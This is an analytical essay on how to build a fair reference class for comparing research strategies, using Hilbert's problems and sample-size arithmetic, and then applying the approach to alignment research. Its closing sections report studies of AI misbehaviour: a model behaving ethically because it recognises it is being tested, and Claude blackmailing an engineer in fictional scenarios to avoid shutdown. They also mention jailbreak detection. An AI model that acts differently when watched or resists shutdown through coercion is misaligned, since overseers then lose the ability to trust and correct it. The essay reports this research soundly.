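The October release could nevertheless supply some direct evidence about tractable subproblems. In about 100 of its 372 cases, the model solved special cases of a problem but not the whole problem. Researchers could track whether people or machines fully solve those problems sooner than problems on which the model made no progress. They would have to account for the possibility that problems with solvable special cases are easier to begin with. They would also need to know which problems the model failed on, but in its announcement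 OpenAI promises only statistics on how many problems the model attempted.

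## How to build a fair reference class

An AI company can log every attempt its models make. Nobody kept such a log for human research programs, so an investigator who wants to compare strategies has to reconstruct one from documents, and a bias can get in at nearly every step. The best protection is to make these decisions, and publish them, before looking up how any program turned out:

| Step | What the investigator fixes in advance | Error it guards against |
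|---|---|---|
| 1 | The quantity to estimate and the dates at which to judge | Picking a date that suits the argument |
| 2 | A list of problems that somebody made before the outcomes were known | Survivorship bias among problems |
| 3 | What counts as a program and when its clock starts | Survivorship bias among programs |
| 4 | How to classify a program's strategy from its early documents | Hindsight bias |
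| 5 | The wording of the core problem | Relabeling |
| 6 | How to count programs that are still running | Calling censored cases failures, or dropping them |
| 7 | The number of programs | Mistaking luck for a difference |

### What to estimate

For a period of t years, the quantity is

D(t) is the probability that the core problem is solved within t years given that the program began with a tractable subproblem, minus the probability that it is solved within t years given that the program attacked it directly.

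The first probability shows whether starting small usually works, and D(t) shows whether it works more often than direct attack. Because the verdict on neural networks depended so heavily on the date, the investigator should choose several values of t in advance, such as 10, 30 and 50 years, and report the results for all of them.

"Solved" also needs a rule about credit. If a program counted as successful whenever anyone solved its problem, all the programs on that problem would have the same outcome, whatever their strategy. A strict rule counts a program as successful only if its own members solve the problem. A broad rule also counts it if the eventual solution depends on one of its results. The strict rule ignores what stalled programs contribute to other people's solutions, while the broad rule favors programs that publish a lot, which tend to be the ones working on subproblems. Reporting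 results under both rules would be sensible.

If a rival solves the problem first without using the program's work, the program has failed under either rule. It isn't censored, because it can no longer succeed, and treating it as censored would inflate the estimated success rate.

### Where to find the programs

The best-known candidate is the list of 23 problems that David Hilbert set for the coming century in *Mathematical Problems* (1900). A second is the list of 125 open questions, suggested by its editors, reviewers and writers, that the journal *Science* published for its 125th anniversary in 2005. Funders' grant records are a third possibility.

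| List | Entries | Follow-up by 2026 | What an entry describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems | 23 | 126 years | A problem, or sometimes a whole area | Few entries, nearly all in pure mathematics |
| *Science*'s questions | 125 | 21 years | A question, often a very broad one | Many have no clear finishing line |
| A funder's grant records | Often thousands | Depends on the year | A project and its plan | Unfunded work is missing |

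Hilbert's list has had the longest follow-up, but some of its entries are too open-ended to finish. Grattan-Guinness (2000), in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, points out that the last entry is a call to develop the calculus of variations further, which one could say of any branch of mathematics. Other entries contain two problems, and the counts in his table add up to between 26 and 30, depending on whether three vague entries are included. An investigator should also work from Hilbert's full text, because a reviewer at the time left out three of the problems.

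*Science*'s questions cover more fields. It is hard to say what would completely answer "What is the universe made of?", but "Is an effective HIV vaccine feasible?" has a clear enough test. At least one entry, the Poincaré conjecture, was already out of date, because Grigori Perelman had proved it in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003, though other mathematicians were still checking them.

Grant records describe programs as well as problems. Before they have any results, applicants state in a proposal what they plan to do first. But they write to win money, and may present a direct attack on a problem as a series of modest steps. Funders usually keep rejected proposals confidential, and people who never applied don't appear in the records.

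Some companies keep fuller records. *Lifting the veil* (Criscuolo, Alexy and colleagues, 2018) uses all of the roughly 40,000 inventions that employees of one large technology company had reported, whether or not the company patented them. The company found no inventive step in almost half. It also kept some valuable inventions secret, so its patents left out good ideas as well as bad ones. When the study used the full record to repeat an earlier patent-based analysis of what makes inventors productive, the main effects kept their direction but their sizes changed substantially. A full record may therefore confirm conclusions drawn from the survivors, but researchers can't know that without collecting it.

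Lists of problems leave out the people who worked on them, and grant records often don't identify a core problem. An investigator could start with the problems on Hilbert's and *Science*'s lists, then search grant records, thesis registers, conference programs and review journals for everyone who tried them. The search has to be equally thorough for solved and unsolved problems, because historians have tracked down the minor contributors to famous solutions but hardly anyone has done this for open problems.

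### What counts as a program

A workable rule for including a program would require at least two people, a stated core problem, and dated evidence of two years' work with a shared approach. Follow-up should start on the day a program first meets all these conditions, not on the day its founder had the idea. Efforts that collapsed within two years never enter the sample, so an earlier start would include two years in which no program in the sample could have failed. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias.

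The rule leaves out people who work alone on a core problem and soon give up, and most of them may be direct attackers. The investigator should list them separately and check whether adding them changes the answer.

A program's strategy is defined by the main target stated in its documents up to the starting date. The program keeps that classification even if it later changes course, just as patients in a drug trial stay in their original group if they stop taking the drug. Otherwise the classification would depend on the outcome, because every program that solves its core problem eventually works on it.

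### Hilbert's tenth problem on the coding form

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation, such as x² + y² = z², to be solved in whole numbers. In his tenth problem, Hilbert asked mathematicians to "devise a process" that would decide in a finite number of steps whether a given Diophantine equation has a solution.

In the 1930s logicians defined exactly what counts as a general process for answering a mathematical question. This made it possible to prove that no such process can determine whether any given Diophantine equation has integer solutions. They also found sets of numbers that a computer program can list, but for which no process can always decide whether a given number belongs. If each listable set could be described by a Diophantine equation, a process for determining whether these equations have solutions would also decide membership in those sets, which is impossible.

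The mathematician Lenore Blum recounts how two people approached this from different starting points. Julia Robinson began in 1948 with a specific question, whether a Diophantine equation could describe the powers of 2. She couldn't settle it, but in 1952 she showed that Diophantine equations could express all exponentiation if somebody found one that linked pairs of numbers a and b so that b stays below aᵃ but, for every fixed k, sometimes exceeds aᵏ. Martin Davis began with listable sets in general and showed that each has an almost Diophantine description.

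In 1961 Davis, Robinson and Hilary Putnam proved that equations could describe every listable set if their exponents could be unknowns. To extend the result to equations without unknown exponents, they needed only Robinson's special equation. Yuri Matiyasevich found such an equation in January 1970 using the Fibonacci numbers, which proved that the process Hilbert wanted does not exist.

Matiyasevich had earlier tried another route. On his adviser's suggestion, he worked on word equations, in which the unknowns are strings of letters. A proof that no process can decide all word equations would have settled the tenth problem too. Here is how the two efforts look on the form:

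| Item | Equations with unknown exponents | Word equations |
|---|---|---|
| Core problem | Find a process for all Diophantine equations, or prove there is none | The same |
| People | Robinson, Davis and Putnam | Matiyasevich, advised by Sergei Maslov |
| Clock starts | 1961, with the joint paper | Perhaps never, since one student did the work |
| First target | The same claim for a wider class of equations | Prove that no process decides word equations |
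| Strategy | Subproblem first | Subproblem first |
| Documents from before the outcome | Papers from 1952 and 1961, and a review of the second | Three notes from 1968 |
| Strict outcome | Not solved by the original members | Not solved |
| Broad outcome | Solved in 1970, after 9 years | Not solved |

Several entries on Hilbert's list required judgment, although the list looks like an excellent example for defenders of small steps. The tenth problem asks for a process, so a coder who took it literally could count a proof that no such process exists as a failure. Earlier in the lecture, however, Hilbert counts impossibility proofs as fully satisfactory solutions, so the coder has to read the whole lecture and not just the problem.

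How to classify the strategy is also debatable. Davis's early work could count as a direct attack, because he worked on the general claim from the start, or as work on a subproblem, because he settled for a weaker version. The starting date matters too. With a 20-year deadline, the program succeeds if it is counted from 1961 but fails if it is counted from 1948, because it would then have taken 22 years.

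The logician Georg Kreisel, who reviewed the paper containing the 1961 theorem at the time, thought the result was probably "not closely connected with Hilbert's tenth problem". The connection looks obvious now because we know the outcome. According to Blum, many mathematicians thought the approach was misguided, and almost nobody else pursued it.

A list of successes would leave out the word equations. In 1977 Gennady Makanin found a process that decides all of them, so Matiyasevich's subproblem could never have led to the core. Number theorists had also spent decades finding methods for particular kinds of Diophantine equation. Any who hoped to build up to a general process had started with a tractable subproblem, and none could have succeeded. A complete search might well find one success and several failures among subproblem-first programs on this one problem.

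### Original wording and unresolved cases

The Navier–Stokes problem shows why the wording matters. It asks whether solutions to the equations that describe how fluids flow always stay smooth, and it is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI showed in September that solutions can blow up. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the institute poses the problem in four versions, and that OpenAI proved the two that amount to a disproof.

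In OpenAI's proof, an outside force drives the fluid. According to 陳 (2026), in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, critics consider a specially designed force a loophole in the problem's wording. In November, two mathematicians announced a result that doesn't use the force. The main analysis should follow the original wording and record the problem as solved in September. The form should also have a separate line for whether the answer serves the purpose people had wanted it for, as in the before-and-after test for relabeling.

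For programs that are still running, the Kaplan–Meier method can use the years observed so far. The study's end date can still change how a case is recorded. Hilbert's eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) dates the announcement of a proof to November 20, 2026. A study that ended that October would have recorded the hypothesis as open after 126 years.

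The proof also makes credit difficult to assign. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found it with the AI model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Nobody has yet explained the mathematical idea behind it, 陳 reports, so someone classifying cases can't easily tell which earlier research programs contributed to it. An investigator interested in human research strategies could stop tracking every problem at the end of 2025 and report later solutions separately.

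### How many programs it takes

Suppose one strategy succeeds 10% of the time and the other 20%. Investigators usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of programs needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Here that gives

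n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196,

or about 200 programs in each group. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| True success rates | Programs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 682 |
| 5% and 10% | 431 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 |

These figures assume that programs succeed or fail independently, but programs on the same problem share its difficulty. With four programs per problem and a correlation of 0.2 between their outcomes, the investigator would need 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as many programs, or about 310 in each group.

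Direct attacks may also be too rare for a random sample to include enough of them. If they make up one program in twenty, the sample would need roughly 1,500 to 2,600 programs in total, depending on which strategy works better. Selecting equal numbers of each kind takes far less work, provided the investigator classifies the programs before looking up their outcomes.

A list of ten famous successes can't be used in this calculation because it contains no failures. Even a fair sample of ten programs would be too small to be of much use. With five programs in each group, a standard test would detect a difference between success rates of 10% and 20% less than 1% of the time. If all ten had begun with a subproblem and one had succeeded, the result would be compatible with a true success rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

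### When the core looks hopeless

Researchers often choose a subproblem because they can't see a way to attack the core. Programs that start small would then face harder problems on average, and a plain comparison would make their strategy look worse than it is. Doctors have the same trouble judging a drug that they give mainly to their sickest patients. In this invented example, starting small is better for both kinds of problem but looks worse overall:

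| How the core looked at the start | Subproblem first | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| Approachable | 15 of 50 succeed (30%) | 36 of 150 succeed (24%) |
| Hopeless | 9 of 150 succeed (6%) | 1 of 50 succeeds (2%) |
| All problems | 24 of 200 succeed (12%) | 37 of 200 succeed (18.5%) |

A fair comparison uses programs whose core problems looked equally hard when they began. If half the problems in each group had looked hopeless, the rates would be 18% for starting small and 13% for direct attack. Matching programs this way requires opinions about difficulty recorded at the time, which mathematicians sometimes leave. For example, Hilbert expected one part of his twelfth problem to be solvable "without very great difficulty" and called the whole problem one of the deepest in number theory.

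Such opinions can be badly wrong. Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled a lecture from around 1920 in which Hilbert said he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that nobody in the room would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The transcendence proof came in 1930, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026. Matching on opinions like these would therefore remove only part of the difference between the groups.

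The investigator can calculate how large the remaining difference would have to be to explain the result. Suppose one strategy appears to succeed twice as often as another. According to a formula that epidemiologists use, a hidden factor could fully explain that doubling only if it were linked to both the choice of strategy and success by a ratio of at least 2 + √2, or about 3.4. Differences in difficulty could well be that large, so even a doubling in a historical sample would not be enough to show that the strategy caused the extra success.

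Only random assignment would remove the problem, and few scientists would agree to have their life's work chosen at random. AI agents offer a limited substitute. Someone could take a fixed list of open problems, tell half of the runs to solve a special case first and the other half to attack the full problem, and give both the same computing budget. This would compare the strategies fairly over hours or days, but it would not show what happens when people spend twenty years on a subproblem, build careers on it, and find it hard to leave.

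### Programs that mix both strategies

Hilbert would have doubted that pure direct attacks exist. He thought that mathematicians mostly fail because they haven't yet solved some simpler problem, and that "all depends" on finding the simpler problems and solving them with methods that generalize. He believed people almost always follow this rule, perhaps without realizing it. His view is an early version of the argument from past successes, but if he was right, that argument has no comparison group.

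A yes-or-no classification is therefore too crude. Coders could instead score how far a program's first target was from the core, from 0 for the full problem to 3 for a special case with no stated route back. They could also record how much of the early work went into that target. Analysts could then test whether success becomes more or less likely as the distance grows. Programs whose documents show an even split should stay in a separate mixed group, because assigning them to another group would leave too much to the coders' discretion.

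Hilbert also described the opposite move, finding a more general problem that includes the original as one case. The form needs a separate code for this because a program that generalizes first is neither working on an easier piece nor attacking the stated problem directly.

### Lists that fame selected

An old list reflects the tastes of whoever made it. Hilbert praised Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem in his introduction but left both off his list. Grattan-Guinness adds that Hilbert neglected applied mathematics and gave too much space to the calculus of variations. Because Hilbert chose the problems before anyone knew the outcomes, his tastes needn't favor either strategy, but they limit which other problems the results apply to.

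More importantly, both lists favored problems that looked manageable. Hilbert wanted problems that were difficult, "yet not completely inaccessible". The editors of Science wanted questions that scientists had a good chance of answering within 25 years, or at least knew how to go about answering. The lists probably contain too few problems that nobody knew how to start on, and people disagree most about strategy for those problems.

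Putting a problem on a famous list also affects later work on it. Even a partial solution to a Hilbert problem has brought its author much prestige, which attracts talent and gives people a reason to describe partial solutions generously. To check how much this matters, an investigator could draw a second sample from obscure sources, such as the open questions at the end of ordinary doctoral theses, and see whether the comparison gives the same result.

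### Coders who know the ending

Hindsight bias in classifying just a few programs could create the whole effect. Suppose that 20 of 200 programs succeed under each strategy. Because the coders know the outcomes, they notice early lemmas that later proved useful in five successful direct attacks, and classify those programs as having begun with a subproblem. The success rates become 25 of 205, or 12%, for starting small and 15 of 195, or 8%, for direct attack, although the true rate is 10% for both.

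One person should therefore assemble the early documents and remove names and later commentary, and two coders should classify the strategy without being told the outcome. A fourth person should judge the outcome without seeing the classification. The coders will still recognize famous cases, since any logician who reads about equations with unknown exponents will think of Hilbert's tenth problem. After each case, they should say whether they recognized it and guess how it ended. If the result holds only for the cases they recognized, hindsight is a likely explanation.

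The form can limit what coders notice. Møller warns against "source-mining", which means searching documents only for material on one narrow matter. Coders could read freely about twenty or so programs before the form is final, then exclude those programs from the count.

Language models could classify thousands of grant abstracts cheaply, but many of the projects' outcomes are already in their training data. Finance researchers, who call this problem lookahead bias, have studied it most closely. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that training data often include both a news story and later articles on how the market reacted, so a model learns events and outcomes together. The paper's test estimates how likely the model is to have seen a text in training and checks whether the model's forecasts are more accurate when that likelihood is higher.

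*DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text from before the period they forecast with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised the returns on the models' stock picks from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for one model, and from 5.9 to 9.7 for another. A third family of models, which forecast poorly in general, did not show this pattern. The effect therefore ranged from modest to large, so an investigator could not safely correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

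Models with a strict cutoff date would make better coders of historical cases. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes instruction-following models trained only on text up to a set year, such as 1999. They are weaker than ordinary models, and the paper suggests comparing them with ordinary models of similar size to estimate the bias from later knowledge. An investigator could have both kinds of model fill in the same form for each case. If the ordinary model classifies more of the eventual successes as subproblem-first, while the two agree about the failures, knowledge of the outcomes has probably influenced its classifications.

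*NoLBERT* (2025) uses only text from 1976 to 1995, partly because words change their meaning. "Running a program" meant organizing an event in the early 1900s and executing code by the end of the century. A model trained on text from all periods can apply later meanings to old documents, even if its training data doesn't include how the work they describe turned out.

None of these models could classify work on the tenth problem blindly, because its solution was published in 1970, before their cutoffs. They suit more recent samples, such as *Science*'s questions. It would be unwise to rely on an ordinary model to ignore what it knows when told to, since Fischhoff's students generally couldn't ignore how an event had ended when he asked them to.

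### A version for one researcher

One person could do a smaller study in about a month, using a funder's public grant abstracts. The National Science Foundation's mathematics awards from the early 1990s would be suitable, because each abstract describes a plan and more than thirty years have passed. The researcher would put the abstracts in random order, remove the names, and keep those that state an unsolved core problem. She would classify plans until she had 60 programs that began with a subproblem and 60 direct attacks. She would post the dated classifications online before looking up what had happened to each core problem, and then assign credit by the strict rule. At an hour per program, this would take about 120 hours, plus the time spent sorting abstracts.

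This would be enough to test whether starting small usually works, a claim that can be tested without a comparison group. If 6 of the 60 subproblem-first programs had succeeded, the true success rate for programs of this kind would probably lie between 5% and 20%, far below half. Even 2 successes in 20 fairly drawn programs would put the rate below about 32%, so a researcher with only a weekend could still learn something about the claim.

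The comparison with direct attack would be weakened much more. The sample would cover only one field in one country and leave out everyone who worked without a grant. Nobody else would check the researcher's classifications, though she could repeat twenty of them a month later to check her consistency. She would have no good measure of how hard each problem had looked, and the strict rule would miss programs like Robinson's, whose results somebody else used to solve the problem. With 60 programs in each group, she would probably detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 10%, but she would miss a difference between 20% and 10% about two times in three.

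## Which past cases resemble alignment research

Even with a perfect sample of past research programs, an alignment researcher would have to choose which class of problems to compare alignment to, because it belongs to many classes with different success rates. The philosopher Alan Hájek wrote about this *reference class problem* in 2007. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons, for example, belongs to two groups with different chances of reaching eighty. Even if both rates are correct, they don't settle which one applies to him. Hájek argued that the problem affects nearly every theory of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

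Alignment is partly an open theoretical problem. At the half-life AI Impacts estimated, mathematicians have about a 6% chance of resolving an open conjecture within ten years. Alignment research also resembles medical research, because its promising laboratory results have to work in the outside world. Only 5% of the promising medical findings in the cohort of 101 were in licensed use after about two decades. One could also compare alignment to landing on Mars, an engineering project that allows no full rehearsal. By 2021, nine of NASA's ten attempts to land a working spacecraft there had succeeded. But of the four landers the Soviet Union sent toward Mars in the early 1970s, only one reached the surface intact, and it stopped transmitting within two minutes.

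In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That works fairly well for the smoker, because insurers have data on millions of people, but a narrow class of research programs would contain very few cases. If only three programs closely resembled alignment and one of them had succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. It is safer to name several classes before looking up the results and then report them all. If starting small beat direct attack in every class, the choice of class would matter less.

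### What a deadline does to a success rate

Many alignment researchers think they have a deadline, whereas Kelvin had no date by which he needed to know what atoms are. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, the institute's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the field "is working under a deadline", so researchers may do better to drop a project that is moving too slowly. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) favors work that pays off within about ten years, and especially within two to five years, in case AI with roughly human abilities across the board (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) arrives that soon.

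Suppose a historical study found that a strategy solves 60% of core problems within a century. If the chance of success is the same every year, the chance within t years is

P(t) = 1 − 0.4^(t/100),

because 40% of the problems are still open after 100 years. For ten years this gives 1 − 0.4^0.1, or about 9%. The table compares this strategy with two others, also invented.

| Strategy | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
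|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, with the same chance every year | 4% | 9% | 17% | 37% | 60% |
| Two steps in a row, each with the same chance every year | 0.5% | 2% | 6% | 27% | 60% |
| Works early or never | 14% | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, researchers have to finish a subproblem before they can start on the rest, and each step takes about 49 years on average. Over a century this does as well as the one-step strategy, but over ten years it does much worse. In the third row, only a fifth of the projects can ever work, and every three years half of the remaining workable ones succeed. A historian looking back over a century would rank this strategy last, even though it is the best choice for someone with ten years left.

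Direct attack may also take several steps, so the table doesn't show that a deadline favors it. Researchers may have finished some of the steps already, though nobody knows how many alignment has left. If the first of the two steps is complete, the chance of finishing the second within ten years is about 18%, and the two-step strategy does as well as the one that works early or never.

Years are also a crude measure of how much research gets done. If alignment researchers, helped by AI, did a century's worth of work in ten years, the first strategy would be back at 60%. At five times the usual pace, it would reach 37%. Wentworth's remark that interpretability might be on track if it had ten times as long rests on similar arithmetic. More labor may not speed up everything, though, because researchers can't answer some questions until the relevant systems exist.

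### Is alignment unlike earlier problems?

The other difference people often cite is that researchers can't test their methods on the systems that matter most, because those systems don't exist yet. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* sets out the strictest version of this view, which it attributes to Soares, Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. They expect capabilities to jump sharply once AI reaches general intelligence, leaving only one attempt to align it. According to the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the staff of the major AI labs don't share this view.

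In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares bases part of his reasoning on an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and for a long time their appetites for food and sex led them to do that well enough. Once people could reason abstractly about almost anything, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without passing on their genes. Soares predicts that the good behavior researchers see in weaker AI systems will likewise fail to carry over to new situations, even as the systems' abilities do. The analogy makes the danger easy to understand, but evolution is a single case and differs from AI training in many ways. Someone who rejects comparisons with past research on the grounds that alignment is unique should be cautious about this comparison too.

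In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about alignment in the future.

Unlike Mendel's peas, some AI models can recognize when they are being tested, which has already made testing harder. Google DeepMind reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

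Engineers who land spacecraft on Mars also can't rehearse the whole descent, but they can test the heat shield and parachute separately and use well-understood physics to predict how the parts will work together. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how a model's behavior changes as it becomes more capable, which is a good reason to be wary of the NASA figure.

The opposing view is that every field looked unique to the people working in it. Nineteenth-century vitalists thought that chemistry could never explain living things. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* recalled language and vision researchers who insisted that neural networks were missing some essence of language, and that scaling them up was therefore not progress toward intelligence. Many held this view well into the era of GPT models. If people in ordinary fields also tend to feel that their problem is special,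 that feeling is poor evidence that alignment is special.

But a deadline or a lack of realistic tests is more than a feeling, and either could change how the strategies compare. A lack of realistic tests hurts tractable work if researchers draw wrong conclusions about later models from results on today's. It may hurt direct attacks just as much. Another commenter argued that theorists working on the hard parts can't reliably tell whether they are approaching something useful or just producing "a bunch of cool math". Google DeepMind holds that research with feedback makes faster progress for the same effort, and that this would matter even if AGI were 20 years away. This claim is about research in general, so a fair historical sample could test it.

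### Work that stays useful once the rest is solved

Wentworth asks whether a piece of work will still be relevant once somebody has solved the rest of the problem, and he expects several things to change unpredictably before then. Researchers can use his question to judge a subproblem without finding a matching case in history.

Julia Robinson's work on Hilbert's tenth problem meets this criterion, because the final proof relied on her 1952 theorem. SHRDLU fails it, because the language models that eventually held conversations in ordinary English did not use its rules about blocks. These judgments are easy to make now, but to apply the criterion in advance, a researcher has to guess what the rest of the solution will look like. In 1870, Kelvin would probably have said that his theorems about vortices would remain relevant to atoms, because he expected the rest of the solution to involve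 vortices.

The criterion can also reject work that helps indirectly. Someone who rejected work on recurrent networks because a better design would replace them would have been right, since the transformer later replaced them. But rejecting that work might also have delayed the discovery of attention, a part of the transformer that came from research on recurrent networks.

In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant argued that many fields have no single hard problem at their center. In medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess, most work improves small components, and the improvements combine. AI development is similar, because developers can generally use better training data alongside a better architecture or better hardware. Another participant replied that researchers in such fields had already solved the central problems, so only the small pieces were left. The first answered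 that many people in deep learning hadn't recognized that the central problem was already solved. If so, it can be reasonable to bet on an existing approach before anyone can show that it is enough.

A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion distinguished new products from standardized fields. For a new product such as a surgical robot, the bottleneck is usually working out what it has to do, and even the best design will be wrong if the requirements are wrong. In a standardized field, engineers already know the requirements, and many small improvements matter more. Alignment currently looks more like the surgical robot, since researchers disagree about what the hard parts are.

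The two participants also disagreed about who will do the later research. The first thought people might hand it over to AI systems before anyone needs a new approach to alignment, and that careful use of current methods could cut the risk of the handover ending in disaster to perhaps 25%. The second thought the handover would be safe only after people had solved the core problem, because AI systems could produce flawed research that looks fine to a human reader. On the first view, today's work needs to stay useful only until the handover, while on the second it has to stay useful for systems built in ways nobody can yet foresee. The two could therefore disagree about most projects even if they accepted the same criterion.

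### Stalled programs on both sides

The history of alignment research is the closest reference class, since its programs share a deadline and most of their difficulties. It includes both direct attacks and work on tractable subproblems that stalled.

In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would make it easier to align. It hoped to avoid relying on gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce errors. At the end of 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing their main efforts on it. MIRI quoted this verdict in its 2024 strategy update.

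Soares didn't know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. If MIRI carried out a good plan badly, another team could try again, but a flaw in the theory would be a reason to stop. The deadline also contributed to the decision to stop, so MIRI might have continued if it had expected AGI later.

A MIRI employee explained at the time that the institute was scaling back the directions it had started in 2017, not its older work on agent foundations. MIRI was also still publishing theoretical work by other researchers, such as Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical framework for an AI whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Many people nonetheless took the announcement as a verdict on all similar work. A historian who treated it as the end of agent foundations would be counting one stalled program as several.

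It is also debatable whether MIRI's research was always a direct attack. One commenter thought its earlier focus on decision theory was partly streetlighting, because decision theory was the problem it could most easily hire people for. MIRI kept most of the work it began in 2017 private, so outsiders can't classify that work from MIRI's early documents.

Research on *sparse autoencoders* is the clearest example of work on a tractable subproblem. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept a person could recognize, which would make the model's internal processing much easier to understand.

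Researchers could easily measure progress on sparse autoencoders by checking how accurately they reproduced a model's activations and how few features they needed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on them and improved those scores. But the team didn't know how accurate an autoencoder had to be to be useful, and it now says it learned little about the main question in the first six months.

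In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members of the team tried the method on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and the team left certain jailbreaks out of the training data to use in the final test. They compared the method with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the activations directly. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half of that gap.

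The team had predicted that a classifier using a few understandable features would cope better with unfamiliar requests, so this was a real test of its reasoning. The features did help the researchers notice misleading formatting in their data. Other results were also discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could do similar things, including spotting bad data, though the paper shares two authors with the Google DeepMind study. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

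Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but did not call them useless. By December 2025 the team had also stopped aiming for a complete account of how neural networks work. It now chooses tasks that it can measure on current models and that seem relevant to AGI, and it tries the simplest method first. Researchers had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less able to recognize tests by using a direction in its activations that they derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work that had gone into them.

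Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new kind of sparse autoencoder in June, so although the program had stalled at Google DeepMind by the end of 2025, it is still a censored case across the field. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a catalog of alignment research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on the larger aim of fully understanding neural networks. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from this aim over the past year, toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

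Both companies announced that they were changing their goals, so this isn't relabeling. It would be if someone later cited the practical successes as proof that the original plan had worked.

Neither MIRI nor Google DeepMind adopted the other's strategy after its disappointment. MIRI said that its next projects were unlikely to resemble approaches popular elsewhere, while Google DeepMind moved to problems with even quicker feedback. Each treated its failure as evidence against a particular program. That may be reasonable, since one failure is weak evidence against a whole strategy, but two such failures also give outsiders little basis for choosing between strategies. We know about both failures largely because the organizations were candid, and other teams may have stopped work without telling anyone. Neither side can yet point to a core problem it has solved.

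### How far alignment training carries over

A more direct test of tractable work is whether fixing one measured problem improves behavior that researchers did not train for. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in fictional situations where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, which reduced misbehavior on the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on situations that resembled the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits.

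The researchers then tried conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. These looked much less like the tests, but a dataset about one twenty-eighth the size of the previous one produced the same improvement, and the model also did better on an audit. In another experiment, they used stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

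All of these projects were tractable and had measurable results, so tractability alone doesn't explain why some kinds of training carried over and others did not. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the reasons for good behavior helps, and their comparisons support this. But they tried many versions of their training data and highlighted the methods that worked surprisingly well, so those methods don't show how often such attempts succeed.

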